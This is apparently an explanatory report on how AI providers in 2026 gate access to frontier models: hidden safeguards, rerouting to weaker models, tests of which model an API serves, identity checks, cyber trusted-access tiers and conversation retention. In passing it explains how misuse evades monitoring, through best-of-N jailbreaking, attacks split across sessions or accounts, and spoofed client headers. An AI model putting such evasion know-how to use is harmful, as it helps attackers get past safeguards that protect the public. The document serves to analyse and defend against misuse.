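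Developers like Ready fall in between, because they don't know which group they belong to. Suppose such a developer sees a 1-in-20 chance of being in the group whose requests are weakened 10% of the time, and otherwise expects no effect. About 2.5% of the developer's weak answers would then involve the safeguard. This is too low to explain any particular failure, but the developer can't rule the safeguard out. If the safeguard were visible, a few weeks without a notice would show the developer that they weren't in the affected group.

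thezvi expected this doubt to spread far beyond the people affected. If a large share of organizations suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd, the total cost can exceed that of a visible filter that triggers ten times as often. The worst result of the visible filter is an answer from Opus 4.8, which is still a good model. Nobody has measured how many developers changed their behavior because of the hidden safeguard, which lasted less than two days, but the reaction to it makes thezvi's argument plausible.

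The 0.03% figure also came from Anthropic alone. Many of the critics thought the true rate must be higher, but outsiders could not check it. Independent testers could count the blocks and fallbacks caused by Fable 5's visible filters. But a hidden safeguard would only have lowered the model's score, and the testers would have concluded that Fable 5 was worse at the subject than it was.

Anthropic could have considered something between full secrecy and a notice for every request. For example, researchers who received a weekly count of their weakened requests would have known whether they were affected, but not which wording had got through. A determined attacker could get around this by spreading different wordings over many accounts, but that is slower and more expensive than reading an immediate notice.

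### OpenAI's late notices

Four months earlier, OpenAI had switched some users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model made for its coding tool Codex, to a weaker model before most of them could receive a notice. In its February 2026 system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the company's "High" level of cybersecurity capability. It couldn't rule this out, so it activated the safeguards for that level.

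According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for signs of suspicious security work and sent risky traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. When OpenAI wrote the page, only the latest alpha version of Codex's command-line program showed users a notice about the switch. OpenAI promised the same notice in its other apps within days.

Many of the checks applied to whole accounts. A developer whose account OpenAI had flagged could get GPT-5.2 instead of the better model, even for harmless work, and could regain access by joining OpenAI's trusted access program. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. It also acknowledged that the monitors might flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to security.

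One paying user described the effect on February 12 in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News. Codex worked normally in the morning but was much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the response. The user later wrote that the rerouting returned even after identity verification. This is only one person's account, but the logged model matches OpenAI's description.

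API customers apparently got a clearer signal. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted a notice that OpenAI would temporarily withdraw access to the model if suspicious traffic passed a set threshold. Requests would then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". This error is inconvenient, but the developer's software can recognize it and stop.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by April, Codex users could see rerouting notices in the command-line program and the app. False flags were still a problem. Vaughan found dozens of reports, including one from a user reorganizing user-interface code and another from someone preparing a machine-learning model for a competition. Vaughan also warned companies with audit requirements that their work might run on a different model from the one they had chosen.

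OpenAI's failure was less serious than Anthropic's original plan, because OpenAI recorded the switch truthfully and intended to announce it. Suppose the hospital firm had used Codex that February and OpenAI had flagged its account. The firm might have sent out several reports before noticing. But if it had kept its logs, it could have identified the reports that GPT-5.2 had produced and repeated those checks. With the hidden Fable 5 safeguard, the logs would have listed Fable 5 for every answer, because Fable 5 did produce them all, so the firm could not have used the logs to find the affected reports.

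For a developer whose account was flagged by mistake, though, the difference was small until the notices arrived, because few people turn on detailed logging unless they already suspect a problem.

### How outsiders can test which model answers

The model name in a response is the easiest to check, but the provider supplies it. Researchers have developed ways to test the answers instead.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time, and comparing single answers doesn't work. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole collections of answers. The tester runs a trusted copy of the model, sends the same prompts several times to both the copy and the API, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

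Their test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It starts with a rule for scoring how similar two answers are, and then combines three averages:

difference = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, so the difference is close to zero.

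Suppose the prompt asks for a color, and two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the copy match 58% of the time. Two from the API match 50% of the time, as do one from the copy and one from the API. The difference is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

A small difference can also arise by chance. To check for this, the tester pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the difference, repeating this many times. If random splits almost never produce a difference as large as the original, the API is probably serving something other than the trusted copy.

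The researchers' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various changes to a model, using an average of only ten answers per prompt. They then applied it to commercial services that offered four of Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published versions, which customers may have thought they were getting. Compressing a model to save money or running it with different software can also change its answers, so this doesn't prove that the companies cheated.

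The test requires a trusted copy of the model, and nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI has one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer can still compare an API's current answers with last week's, or compare the answers two accounts receive. That could reveal a switch like OpenAI's, which moved flagged accounts to a different model for all their work.

Detecting a switch is much harder if the provider switches only some requests. Suppose the API in the color example serves the trusted model 90% of the time and the other model 10% of the time. It then answers "blue" 68% of the time, compared with 50% under a complete switch, and the difference falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. The measure is proportional to the square of the share of switched requests, so a tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect a 10% switch as a complete one.

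A safeguard that depends on the topic is even harder to find. If it weakens the answers to 0.03% of requests, a random sample of 1,000 ordinary requests has a 74% chance of including none of them. The tester could send only questions about training AI models, but the safeguard would then weaken the answers on both accounts, so comparing them would not reveal the safeguard. The tester could also ask for the same piece of engineering twice, once for a language model and once for a weather simulation. But if the answer for the language model is worse, that may be because the task is harder.

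*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such tests work when a provider tries to avoid detection. A provider might switch models at random, use a slightly compressed version, or recognize well-known test questions and serve the real model for those. The researchers found that tests based only on the text of the answers have serious limits in these cases. Tests that use the probabilities the model assigned to each possible word are stronger, but many providers don't reveal those probabilities.

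Some chips have a protected area that can produce a signed record of the model and software running inside it, and the provider can't easily forge that record. A customer could use it to check that every answer came from the promised model. To rule out a safeguard like the one in Fable 5, the record would also have to cover the software that prepares each request and adjusts the model as it runs, and someone outside the company would have to inspect that software. The provider would have to agree to all of this.

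## What must developers reveal to get full access?

Developers whose work keeps triggering a filter can often get a less restricted model if they tell the provider more about themselves. Providers want proof of who the developer is and want to keep a record of what the developer does with the model. Freelancers and tiny firms have the most trouble proving who they are. Record-keeping causes more trouble for banks and law firms, which have promised to keep other people's information private.

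### Identity checks for ordinary API access

According to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, OpenAI began asking API customers for identity documents in April 2025. Customers that passed became Verified Organizations and could use the most advanced models. Objections soon appeared on OpenAI's developer forum. One post, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, complained that an ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, even if its owner ran several. It also raised concerns about what would happen to the biometric data if the firm holding it went bankrupt or was hacked.

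OpenAI may now check the person, the business or both, depending on the product, according to its *API Organization Verification*. A person needs an original, physical ID from a supported country and may have to take a selfie to compare with the ID photo. Accepted IDs include passports, driver's licenses and residence permits, but OpenAI rejects scans, screenshots and digital licenses. A business must give its legal name and address. If OpenAI asks, the business must also give a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant is authorized to act for it. OpenAI may compare these details with official registers.

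Each person can verify only one account or organization, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. The limit is awkward for a freelancer who manages accounts for three clients, but without one, a person with a genuine passport could open fifty accounts and sell them.

If verification fails, OpenAI's staff can't override the result and can only give a list of common reasons, such as a blurry photo. Applicants learn from the notice whether they can retry or appeal. Rejected customers keep the access they already had but can't use anything that requires verification.

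Developers have posted many complaints about failed checks. The forum user ryanlldridge submitted a screen capture of an ID instead of a photo of the card, and then found that verification was no longer available to the organization. A reply confirmed that one rejected attempt can make an organization ineligible to try again. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer working alone completed every step and saw a success message, but then found the status "Identity rejected" and no way to retry. These reports are anecdotal and don't establish how often checks fail, since people who passed in two minutes had little reason to post.

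### Trusted access programs for security work

Security specialists, whom the filters interrupt most, have to prove more than their identity. OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access programs with several tiers, and applicants who prove more get fewer refusals. OpenAI launched its program in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. The table is based on OpenAI's help page from late November and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December.

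| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals, companies, governments | Reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Companies | Advanced security assessments, controlled research into flaws |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organizations | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming that a flaw is real |
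| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what approval changes. OpenAI asked its models to write a demonstration attack for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. A defender might want this to check that a patch works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for verified users wrote and documented the attack. OpenAI then asked the models to test the attack on a live server. The version for verified users declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, broke into the test server.

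OpenAI introduced Blue and Red in August along with a newer permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) tests how often each model answers advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, answered 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, answered 95.0%. Blue removes the external filter, but the model itself still refuses nearly all of these requests. Blue may help much more with the everyday defensive work it is meant for, but OpenAI gave no figure for that.

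Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue users get the same safeguards as people who never applied. Red reduces refusals on those two models, but individuals can't apply for it. Daybreak is off by default, so even approved users have to switch it on.

#### OpenAI's hardware keys

Individuals in Daybreak need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that they plug into a computer or tap against a phone. Logging in requires a secret that never leaves the key, so a thief who tricks the owner into typing a password on a fake page still can't get in. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because OpenAI wants one that nobody can copy to another device.

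Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that members without a key would return to standard access after September 1, 2026. OpenAI's current troubleshooting page gives existing users until October 1. Users who lose their keys can recover the account with a saved recovery key after 48 hours, but those who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently. Organizations follow a separate process, and in May OpenAI let them attest that their company login resisted phishing.

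This arrangement can leave an individual who works for a company without access. The account setting that Daybreak requires isn't available on employer-managed accounts. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a forum user reports having been in the program since mid-April with a work address. OpenAI's support staff suggested switching to a personal address, and the new account then failed verification. This is only one user's report, but it is consistent with OpenAI's published rules.

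#### Anthropic's evidence requirements

Anthropic asks for different evidence at each tier. For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity or business and describe their security work. Organizations must also use multi-factor login and replace their API keys every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login and stop accepting long-lived keys. An API key works for anyone who copies it, so Anthropic wants developers to switch to short-lived credentials that the developers' own cloud systems help issue.

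Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing. An established testing firm can meet this requirement with one credential, such as a recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its testing services and supply a recent client reference or redacted report. The ten-person firm that checks hospital software could meet these conditions if two of its staff are certified testers, but two excellent researchers who founded a company last spring could not. Anthropic also wants background checks and company-controlled devices, which cost a small firm more per person than they cost a bank.

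Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify an organization. Anthropic forbids some uses at every tier, including denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

Biologists have to apply to a separate program, the Life Sciences Verification Program. The cyber tiers don't change the biology filter, so a laboratory can't use its security team's approval to get help with virology.

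#### Firms that work for customers

Approval usually covers only a company's own systems, but the hospital firm's business is checking other people's. Under Anthropic's rules, the firm must first get approval for internal use, then apply again for each service it sells. It can offer a managed service in which its staff run the model and the hospital receives only a finished, reviewed report. It can also offer software that hospitals use themselves, provided they can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

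OpenAI lets Daybreak members test systems they have explicit permission to test, but it forbids using Daybreak in customer-facing workflows, so a hospital's written permission might not be enough. OpenAI directs companies with customer-facing products to a separate partner program.

#### What a rejected applicant can do

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence, but this isn't the same as appealing a wrong decision. If the problem is the ID check, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* offers several attempts, then a help form, with a separate appeal form for banned accounts.

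OpenAI was stricter at first. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support told a user that the program offered no retries or appeals. OpenAI repeated this rule on its help page in August. On the same page, it admitted that its own technical error had removed some individuals' access to Blue. They could reapply, but OpenAI didn't promise to restore their access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported losing access on August 19 and then finding the account listed as possibly ineligible.

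OpenAI has since relaxed the rule slightly and now lets some applicants try again. Support staff still can't change a result or describe the checks behind it. An approved user whose harmless request is blocked can send support the details, so contesting a single refusal is easier than contesting exclusion from the whole program. One reason for some secrecy is that an impostor who learned why a forged document failed could make a better one, but this doesn't apply to someone OpenAI approved and then removed by mistake.

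### Does verification reduce misuse?

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the best argument for verification. A filter can't distinguish a system's owner from an intruder who sends the same request, but information about the sender can help separate the two.

OpenAI also presented verification as the fairer way to ration access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's April expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams with Anthropic's plan, under which only about 40 organizations were getting Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised clear, objective criteria and said it was not appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

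This is a good principle, but OpenAI has only partly followed it. A valid passport is an objective criterion. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgment and probably favors well-known companies. Anthropic's list of evidence for testing firms is easier to check, although providing that evidence doesn't guarantee approval.

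The two companies have also swapped positions on access for individuals. Anthropic's product page describes Mythos as a model for vetted organizations, but the company's verification program now admits individuals to Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2. An independent researcher can therefore apply for reduced cyber safeguards on Anthropic's strongest public model but not on OpenAI's newest models.

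Whether verification reduces misuse depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, suppose 10,000 people want a model without the cyber filter, and 100 of them are attackers. The identity check turns away 90 attackers and, by mistake, 5% of the 9,900 defenders. Suppose also that each attacker tries once and that the ordinary filter stops 99% of attacks.

| Policy | Attacks that get through | Defenders who can work without the filter |
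|---|---|---|
| Filter for everyone | 1 | 0 |
| No filter for verified users | About 11 | 9,405 |
| No filter for anyone | 100 | 9,900 |

Verification is much safer than dropping the filter for everyone, but it lets through more attacks than filtering everyone. The ten attackers who pass the check cause nearly all of the extra harm. Verification also lets more than 9,000 defenders work freely, and they may prevent far more than ten attacks. Its value therefore depends on both how well the check works and what defenders do with their access.

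OpenAI's August announcement doesn't settle either question. The 95% figure measures how willing the model is to answer, and it would be the same if every user were an attacker. The announcement doesn't give the share of verified accounts that OpenAI later suspended for misuse, or compare misuse before and after a check became compulsory, either of which would be more useful. According to the announcement, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and reported them to Google. This shows that a permissive model can help defenders, though those researchers didn't have to pass an outside identity check.

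Some indirect evidence suggests that sign-up checks hinder attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found attackers buying access from illegal resellers, which would make little sense if they could easily get it themselves. But it also means that they can get around the checks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse involving credentials stolen from business customers. An identity check at sign-up doesn't help if the account's real owner passed it and a thief then stole the credentials. OpenAI's hardware keys and Anthropic's short-lived credentials address this problem more directly, so they may improve safety more than a second selfie check would, though they don't stop a verified person from renting out access.

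#### Who pays for the checks

Verification creates a new privacy risk. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to collect and hold the IDs and selfies. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images, train models on them or use them for anything except verification and its legal and safety duties, though its staff can view them, for example to review an appeal. Keeping the images off Anthropic's systems leaves one fewer copy to steal. But forum users also describe Persona checks at OpenAI, so a breach at Persona could affect customers of both companies, who can't change their faces as they could a stolen password.

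Some developers can't take part because of where they live. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries and territories. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the security-key standard, noted that OpenAI was also tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. In the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, someone asked whether a Russian ID would work. Another user answered that OpenAI's help page amounted to "try it out and see", which is risky because one failed attempt can be final. Country rules may keep out some state-backed attackers, but those attackers are also the best able to obtain foreign documents, an option that honest defenders in excluded countries don't have.

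Independent researchers also carry burdens that a company would spread over many employees. They buy the key, hand over their own ID and lose access if their plan lapses. OpenAI has tried to lower some of the costs. Forrester reported special prices for keys from the manufacturer Yubico. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services. That may help a hospital's security team more than a freelancer who looks for flaws in the hospital's software.

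### Why providers want to keep conversations

In the example above, ten attackers pass the identity check. After that, the provider can recognize them only by what they do. If monitoring stopped nine of the ten before they did damage, the number of successful attacks would fall from about 11 to about 2. This is why Anthropic requires data retention from members of its cyber program unless they have an exemption.

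Anthropic's broader 30-day storage rule for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similar models took effect on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across many requests. The attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through.

If each version of a request has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tries 300 versions has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The filter didn't recognize the successful version, so checking it again may reveal nothing. The provider can learn much more from the other 299 near-copies, but only if it still has them.

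An attacker can also split a job across sessions. They might ask in one session which services a server exposes, in another how to read a database without its usual software, and in a third how to compress a large folder and send it elsewhere. System administrators do all of these things, but they look like data theft when done in that order on a system the user doesn't own. Stolen credentials pose a similar problem, since a provider can hardly notice unusual behavior on an account without some record of what is usual.

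A provider could delete the text of requests and still catch crude attacks by counting how many requests the filter blocked from each account. But those counts wouldn't reveal that twenty accounts are sending versions of the same prompt, or that three harmless-looking tasks belong together. Anthropic's argument for storing text is therefore sound for the most sophisticated attacks. It doesn't establish that 30 days is the right period, since an attacker willing to spread a job over two months could outlast that period.

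#### Why regulated firms objected

The rule changed little for most users. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans, and OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. But companies with zero data retention agreements had to give up that protection to use the new model.

By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as after an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it had been flagged or Anthropic had a legal duty to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

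Many companies in regulated industries still couldn't accept this. A bank that lets a new company store its data may have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts. Other rules control who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. Even a careful and honest reviewer at Anthropic would be an outsider, so if the reviewer opened a law firm's file to clear a false alarm, the firm could have broken its duty to a client even though nobody had misused anything.

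Stored data can also end up in court. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats users had erased. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI said the order didn't affect its zero-retention customers because it had never stored their data.

The article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of AI reasoning, didn't run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Outsiders lost an independent measurement because of a privacy rule. In a risk report that August, Anthropic conceded that customers used to zero data retention would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business if rivals didn't adopt a similar one.

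### Moving the records to the customer

OpenAI offered an alternative first. On August 19, 2026, it announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* that it would keep offering zero retention for its best models, and it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the conversations on its own infrastructure, and OpenAI's software looks for patterns across them. If the software finds one, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity. OpenAI then decides whether to act against the account. To appeal, the customer can share the relevant conversations.

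Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called OpenAI's plan a competitive wedge against Anthropic, whose own plan leaked a day later. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1. Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, so the work was probably well under way before OpenAI's announcement.

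Anthropic's system works similarly. A bank uses Claude as usual, but the record of each conversation can go to the bank's own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, encrypted with the bank's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or stolen credentials. The systems send any warning to the bank, whose employees investigate it. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation. Anthropic charges nothing for this, though the bank pays its cloud company for storage.

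The bank therefore gets more control but also more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that a security department that adopts the system needs people to review the alerts. A large bank already has people for this, but a ten-person firm would have to take somebody off other work.

Both systems still read the data. The DeepLearning.AI article stressed that promising employees can't see something is different from promising the company's software can't. The software has to decrypt conversations to find patterns in them. The article also noted that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since produced a technical paper, so customers can examine how OpenAI says its system works, but they can't use the paper to confirm that the system in use matches the description.

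The designs differ in what happens when the customer is the one misusing the model. OpenAI receives a signal and can close the account, while Anthropic's announcement describes warnings that go directly to the customer. Such warnings work well if a thief has stolen a bank's credentials or an AI agent has started attacking other systems, because the bank wants to know, but they work badly if the customer's own managers are misusing the model. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organizations, which should reduce this risk but makes the initial check of each customer more important.

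#### How far the rollout has come

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases and make it broadly available in the fall of 2026. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on November 24 that it had entered public beta, and *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the same a day later. In early December, Anthropic's page on the cyber program still listed general availability as upcoming. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention until the system is generally available.

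The delay affects some security teams. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support the human review of warnings that Anthropic's cyber program normally requires. Bedrock customers can join the program only if they have an exemption from data retention, and the rest have to wait for the new system or use Claude some other way. Still, these customers have more options than in April, when Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* listed zero-retention organizations as ineligible.

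OpenAI's developer documentation now lists Private Safety Processing as an option for customers approved for zero retention. OpenAI requires Private Safety Processing for zero-retention projects that use GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ less on data retention than Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) suggests. OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular customers from zero retention on certain models, after written notice. Under one version of this exclusion, it stores their conversations in encrypted form, and no human reviews them unless the law requires it. Under the other, which OpenAI uses to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read conversations that its classifiers flag. The notice helps developers plan, but a hospital that has promised its patients zero retention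 would still have to stop using the model.

### What large customers got and individuals didn't

The largest customers helped write the new terms. Anthropic consulted a group whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Bank of America, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100. Less than three months after the 30-day rule took effect, eligible companies had zero retention on Fable 5 again and a plan for keeping their data permanently under their own control.

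Individuals got no comparable offer. Anthropic stores conversations on its Pro and Max plans, and an independent researcher who joins the cyber program must accept retention too. OpenAI's zero retention never applied to individual ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. An individual can get a less restricted model by giving up more privacy, while a bank can now apply for one and keep its conversations in its own cloud account.

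Some of this difference is reasonable. A bank has trained investigators, regulators watching it and a reason to catch a dishonest employee. A lone attacker who received the warnings about their own account would just know to open another one. Someone else therefore needs to review an individual's records, and the provider is the obvious candidate.

The difference in how false alarms are resolved is harder to defend. At the bank, a colleague who knows the project can dismiss the warning. An independent researcher has to hope that a stranger at the provider understands why a harmless test looks like an attack. The researcher is also more likely to set off alarms, because security work is most of what they do.

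The hospital firm has to protect any patient records its tests turn up as carefully as the hospital would, but it has no more bargaining power than a freelancer. It can apply for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the form doesn't guarantee access. If Anthropic turns it down, the firm can accept 30-day storage, provided its contracts with the hospitals allow this. Otherwise it has to use an older model that the retention rule doesn't cover.

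## When does an access rule protect safety, and when does it protect the business?

Identity checks and data storage plausibly serve safety, even where they favor large customers. Other access rules affect developers just as much but have less to do with safety. In 2026, Anthropic and Google stopped subscribers from using flat-rate plans in third-party software. Anthropic also restricts competitors and Chinese-owned companies. Providers often cite safeguards and misuse when explaining such rules, so developers have to work out for themselves which reasons apply.

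### Two prices for the same model

An API key and a subscription token can both give access to the same model. A program that runs all night costs more than one that runs for an hour if they use a key, but both cost the same with a token as long as they stay within the plan's usage limits.

According to Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, subscription logins are for ordinary use of Claude Code and the company's other apps, and anyone building a product should use an API key. Outside developers may not offer a Claude login in their own apps or send requests through a customer's plan, but they may include an unmodified copy of Claude Code in a product and let each customer sign in to it. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these rules without notice.

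The subscription and API prices are far apart. Anthropic's Max plan cost up to $200 a month in January 2026, and VentureBeat quoted a user who estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily cost over $1,000 through the API. If four engineers at the hospital firm worked that heavily, the firm would pay $800 a month for plans or more than $4,000 for API use. The gap is wider for agents that run without supervision. The Next Web (2026) put a full day of one agent's use at $1,000 to $5,000 in API costs, though the plans' limits presumably stopped most subscribers long before they could run one every day for a month.

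Third-party clients such as OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, got the subscription price by imitating Anthropic's own program, Claude Code. Software identifies itself to a server through labels called headers, and OpenCode sent headers that falsely identified its requests as coming from Claude Code. Developers also had reasons besides price to use OpenCode. In Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a developer complained about freezes and flickering in Claude Code and strongly preferred OpenCode's interface.

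The developer Mark Jaquith asked why Anthropic should care which client subscribers use, since they pay the same fee and have the same usage limits in any of them. It probably matters because a flat-rate plan depends on most people staying well below the limit. Suppose 100 subscribers pay $200 each, or $20,000 in total, and the limit allows each of them $1,000 of usage at API prices. If 90 of them use $100 worth and 10 use the full amount, the total is $19,000. If 20 of the light users then start running agents overnight and reach the limit too, the total rises to $37,000. These numbers are invented, and the real loss would be smaller because API prices presumably include a profit. But a client that makes the limit easy to reach can still make the plan's price too low to cover usage, even if nobody exceeds the limit.

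### Anthropic's block and the legal demands

On January 9, 2026, OpenCode and other third-party clients stopped connecting to Claude subscriptions. Anthropic hadn't announced the change. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, then said on X that the company had tightened its "safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness".

PiunikaWeb (2026) summarized Shihipar's reasons. The clients broke the terms of service, and they produced unusual traffic without the usage data (telemetry) that Claude Code sends back, which made it harder for Anthropic to trace bugs, set usage limits and help customers. Users also tended to blame the model when a client failed. Anthropic's abuse filters had automatically banned some subscribers. Anthropic called this a mistake and lifted all the bans it knew of.

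OpenCode's makers quickly launched a $200 plan that reportedly provided access to Claude through a business API. They also worked with OpenAI to let people use ChatGPT plans in OpenCode. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called Anthropic's block "very customer hostile". The developer banteg thought the block was the gentlest response possible, because Anthropic could have closed accounts or billed people retroactively at API prices.

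The written rules became more explicit after the block. Shihipar had said that Anthropic planned to clarify the policy on its login screen, which suggests that many users hadn't understood it. According to the timeline in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, Anthropic updated its consumer terms between February 17 and 20 to limit tokens from individual plans to Claude Code and Claude.ai. On March 19 it sent legal demands to OpenCode, which removed its Claude subscription plugin. AI Productivity quoted OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, as writing that the team had tried to persuade Anthropic "but they sent lawyers".

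The next change affected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can handle email, calendars and code around the clock. Late on Friday, April 3, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover it. Users could still run Claude in OpenClaw if they paid through the API or bought "extra usage" on top of their plan. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that Cherny attributed the change to capacity: "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools."

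Anthropic's later statements are hard to reconcile. A June 15 update to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* paused a planned change and confirmed that "third-party app usage" still counted toward subscription limits. But in July the Invidious Musings blogger signed in to Claude through Pi, another third-party client, and saw a warning that Anthropic would bill such use per token, outside the plan. Both can be true if the help page referred only to apps built with Anthropic's own toolkit, the Agent SDK. But a developer could easily misread the page, and the mistake could cost hundreds of dollars a month. Since October 7, Max, Ultra and Team plans have included some monthly API credits, so those subscribers can at least try the approved route without paying more.

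### Google's suspensions and OpenAI's open login

Google enforced a similar rule more harshly. In February 2026 it suspended subscribers who had used their logins for Antigravity, its coding platform, in OpenClaw and other tools. Some were paying $250 a month. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that they received no warning email, and that over 90% of the traffic on many of the accounts came from outside Antigravity.

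Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, described the traffic as "malicious usage" that had made the service much worse for everyone else. In the same post, which VentureBeat reproduced, Mohan acknowledged that some of these users hadn't known about the rule and wrote that Google had "limited capacity" and wanted to "be fair to our actual users". Someone who unknowingly used a paid plan in the wrong program broke the terms, but not maliciously.

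On Google's developer forum, one subscriber reported in the thread *About* that they had sent three appeals without an answer. Another received no message that Google had restored their account and found out by chance. In *Explanation regarding the suspension of my account*, an OpenClaw user wrote that the tool hadn't warned them either. Reports conflict on how far the suspensions went. Google said it had cut off only Antigravity, but DeepakNess, a developer's blog, pointed to someone who had reportedly lost an entire Google account after connecting Gmail to OpenClaw.

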